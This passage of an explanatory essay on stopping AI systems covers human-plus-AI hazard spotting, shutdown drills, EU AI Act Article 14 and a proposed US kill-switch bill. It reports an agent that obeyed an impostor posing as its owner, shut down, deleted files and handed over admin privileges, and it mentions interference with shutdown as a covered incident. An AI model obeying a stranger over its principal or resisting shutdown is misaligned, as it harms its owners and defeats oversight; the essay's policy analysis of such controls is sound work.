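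The second watcher could be software. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 6% of the hazards. Radpour accepts that the gain shrinks when people defer to the assistant.

A clinical study that Radpour cites is a reason for caution about the size of the gain. AI support reduced the diagnostic error rate from 22% to 12%, or by about 45%. An assistant that caught 70% of the clinicians' errors would have reduced the rate to 6.6%. The clinical tool may have been weaker than Radpour's hypothetical one, or its errors may have overlapped with the clinicians'.

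Giving more people the power to stop an AI also gives an impostor more people to impersonate. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match that of the agent's owner. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A company can require proof of identity for a stop command, but this causes some delay in a real emergency.

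### Unannounced drills

Drills can show whether the other designs work. The company could feed a realistic anomaly into the officer's displays without warning, then record when the officer noticed it, reached a decision and pressed the switch. Twenty drills would give only a rough success rate, but the separate times would show which step caused the delay.

An officer who takes the drill seriously may shut off the real service, so every successful drill could interrupt service to customers. The company can avoid this by disconnecting the switch during the drill, but then the switch wouldn't work if a real emergency occurred. Frequent drills could also teach officers to assume that the next anomaly is another exercise. Using a copy of the service solves the first two problems, but officers who know it is a copy have no reason to hesitate.

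### Legal requirements in late 2026

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

The EU rule covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly by their use, such as biometric identification. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to let human overseers halt such a system in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. For some biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. That check guards against acting on a wrong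 match and does not help anyone stop the system sooner.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 14 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

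Article 14 also leaves the main questions about the human role unanswered. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the stop button. A company must suspend a high-risk system it uses if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and its sponsor wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Operators would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system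 down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The operator would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would have to verify this. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

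Two provisions would limit the bill's reach. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model. It also exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A switch broken for 30 days a year would be unavailable 8% of the time, raising the duty officer's total chance of failure from 0.199 to about 0.265.

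Neither Article 14 nor the bill sets a maximum probability of human failure, limits how long a person may take to respond, or requires drills. The bill's only timing requirement is that a company carry out certain duties under an order "as soon as practicable". The closest provision Perez describes is in a voluntary Microsoft standard, which asks developers to state how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere. This measures how fast the equipment works after someone has decided to use it.

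A regulator could use the limit of 0.1 that the process industries commonly apply to an operator's response to an alarm. The duty officer's mechanism would not meet it. If the switch and the control stayed the same, the chance of failing to notice and understand the danger and the chance of failing to decide would each have to drop from 0.1 to about 0.046.
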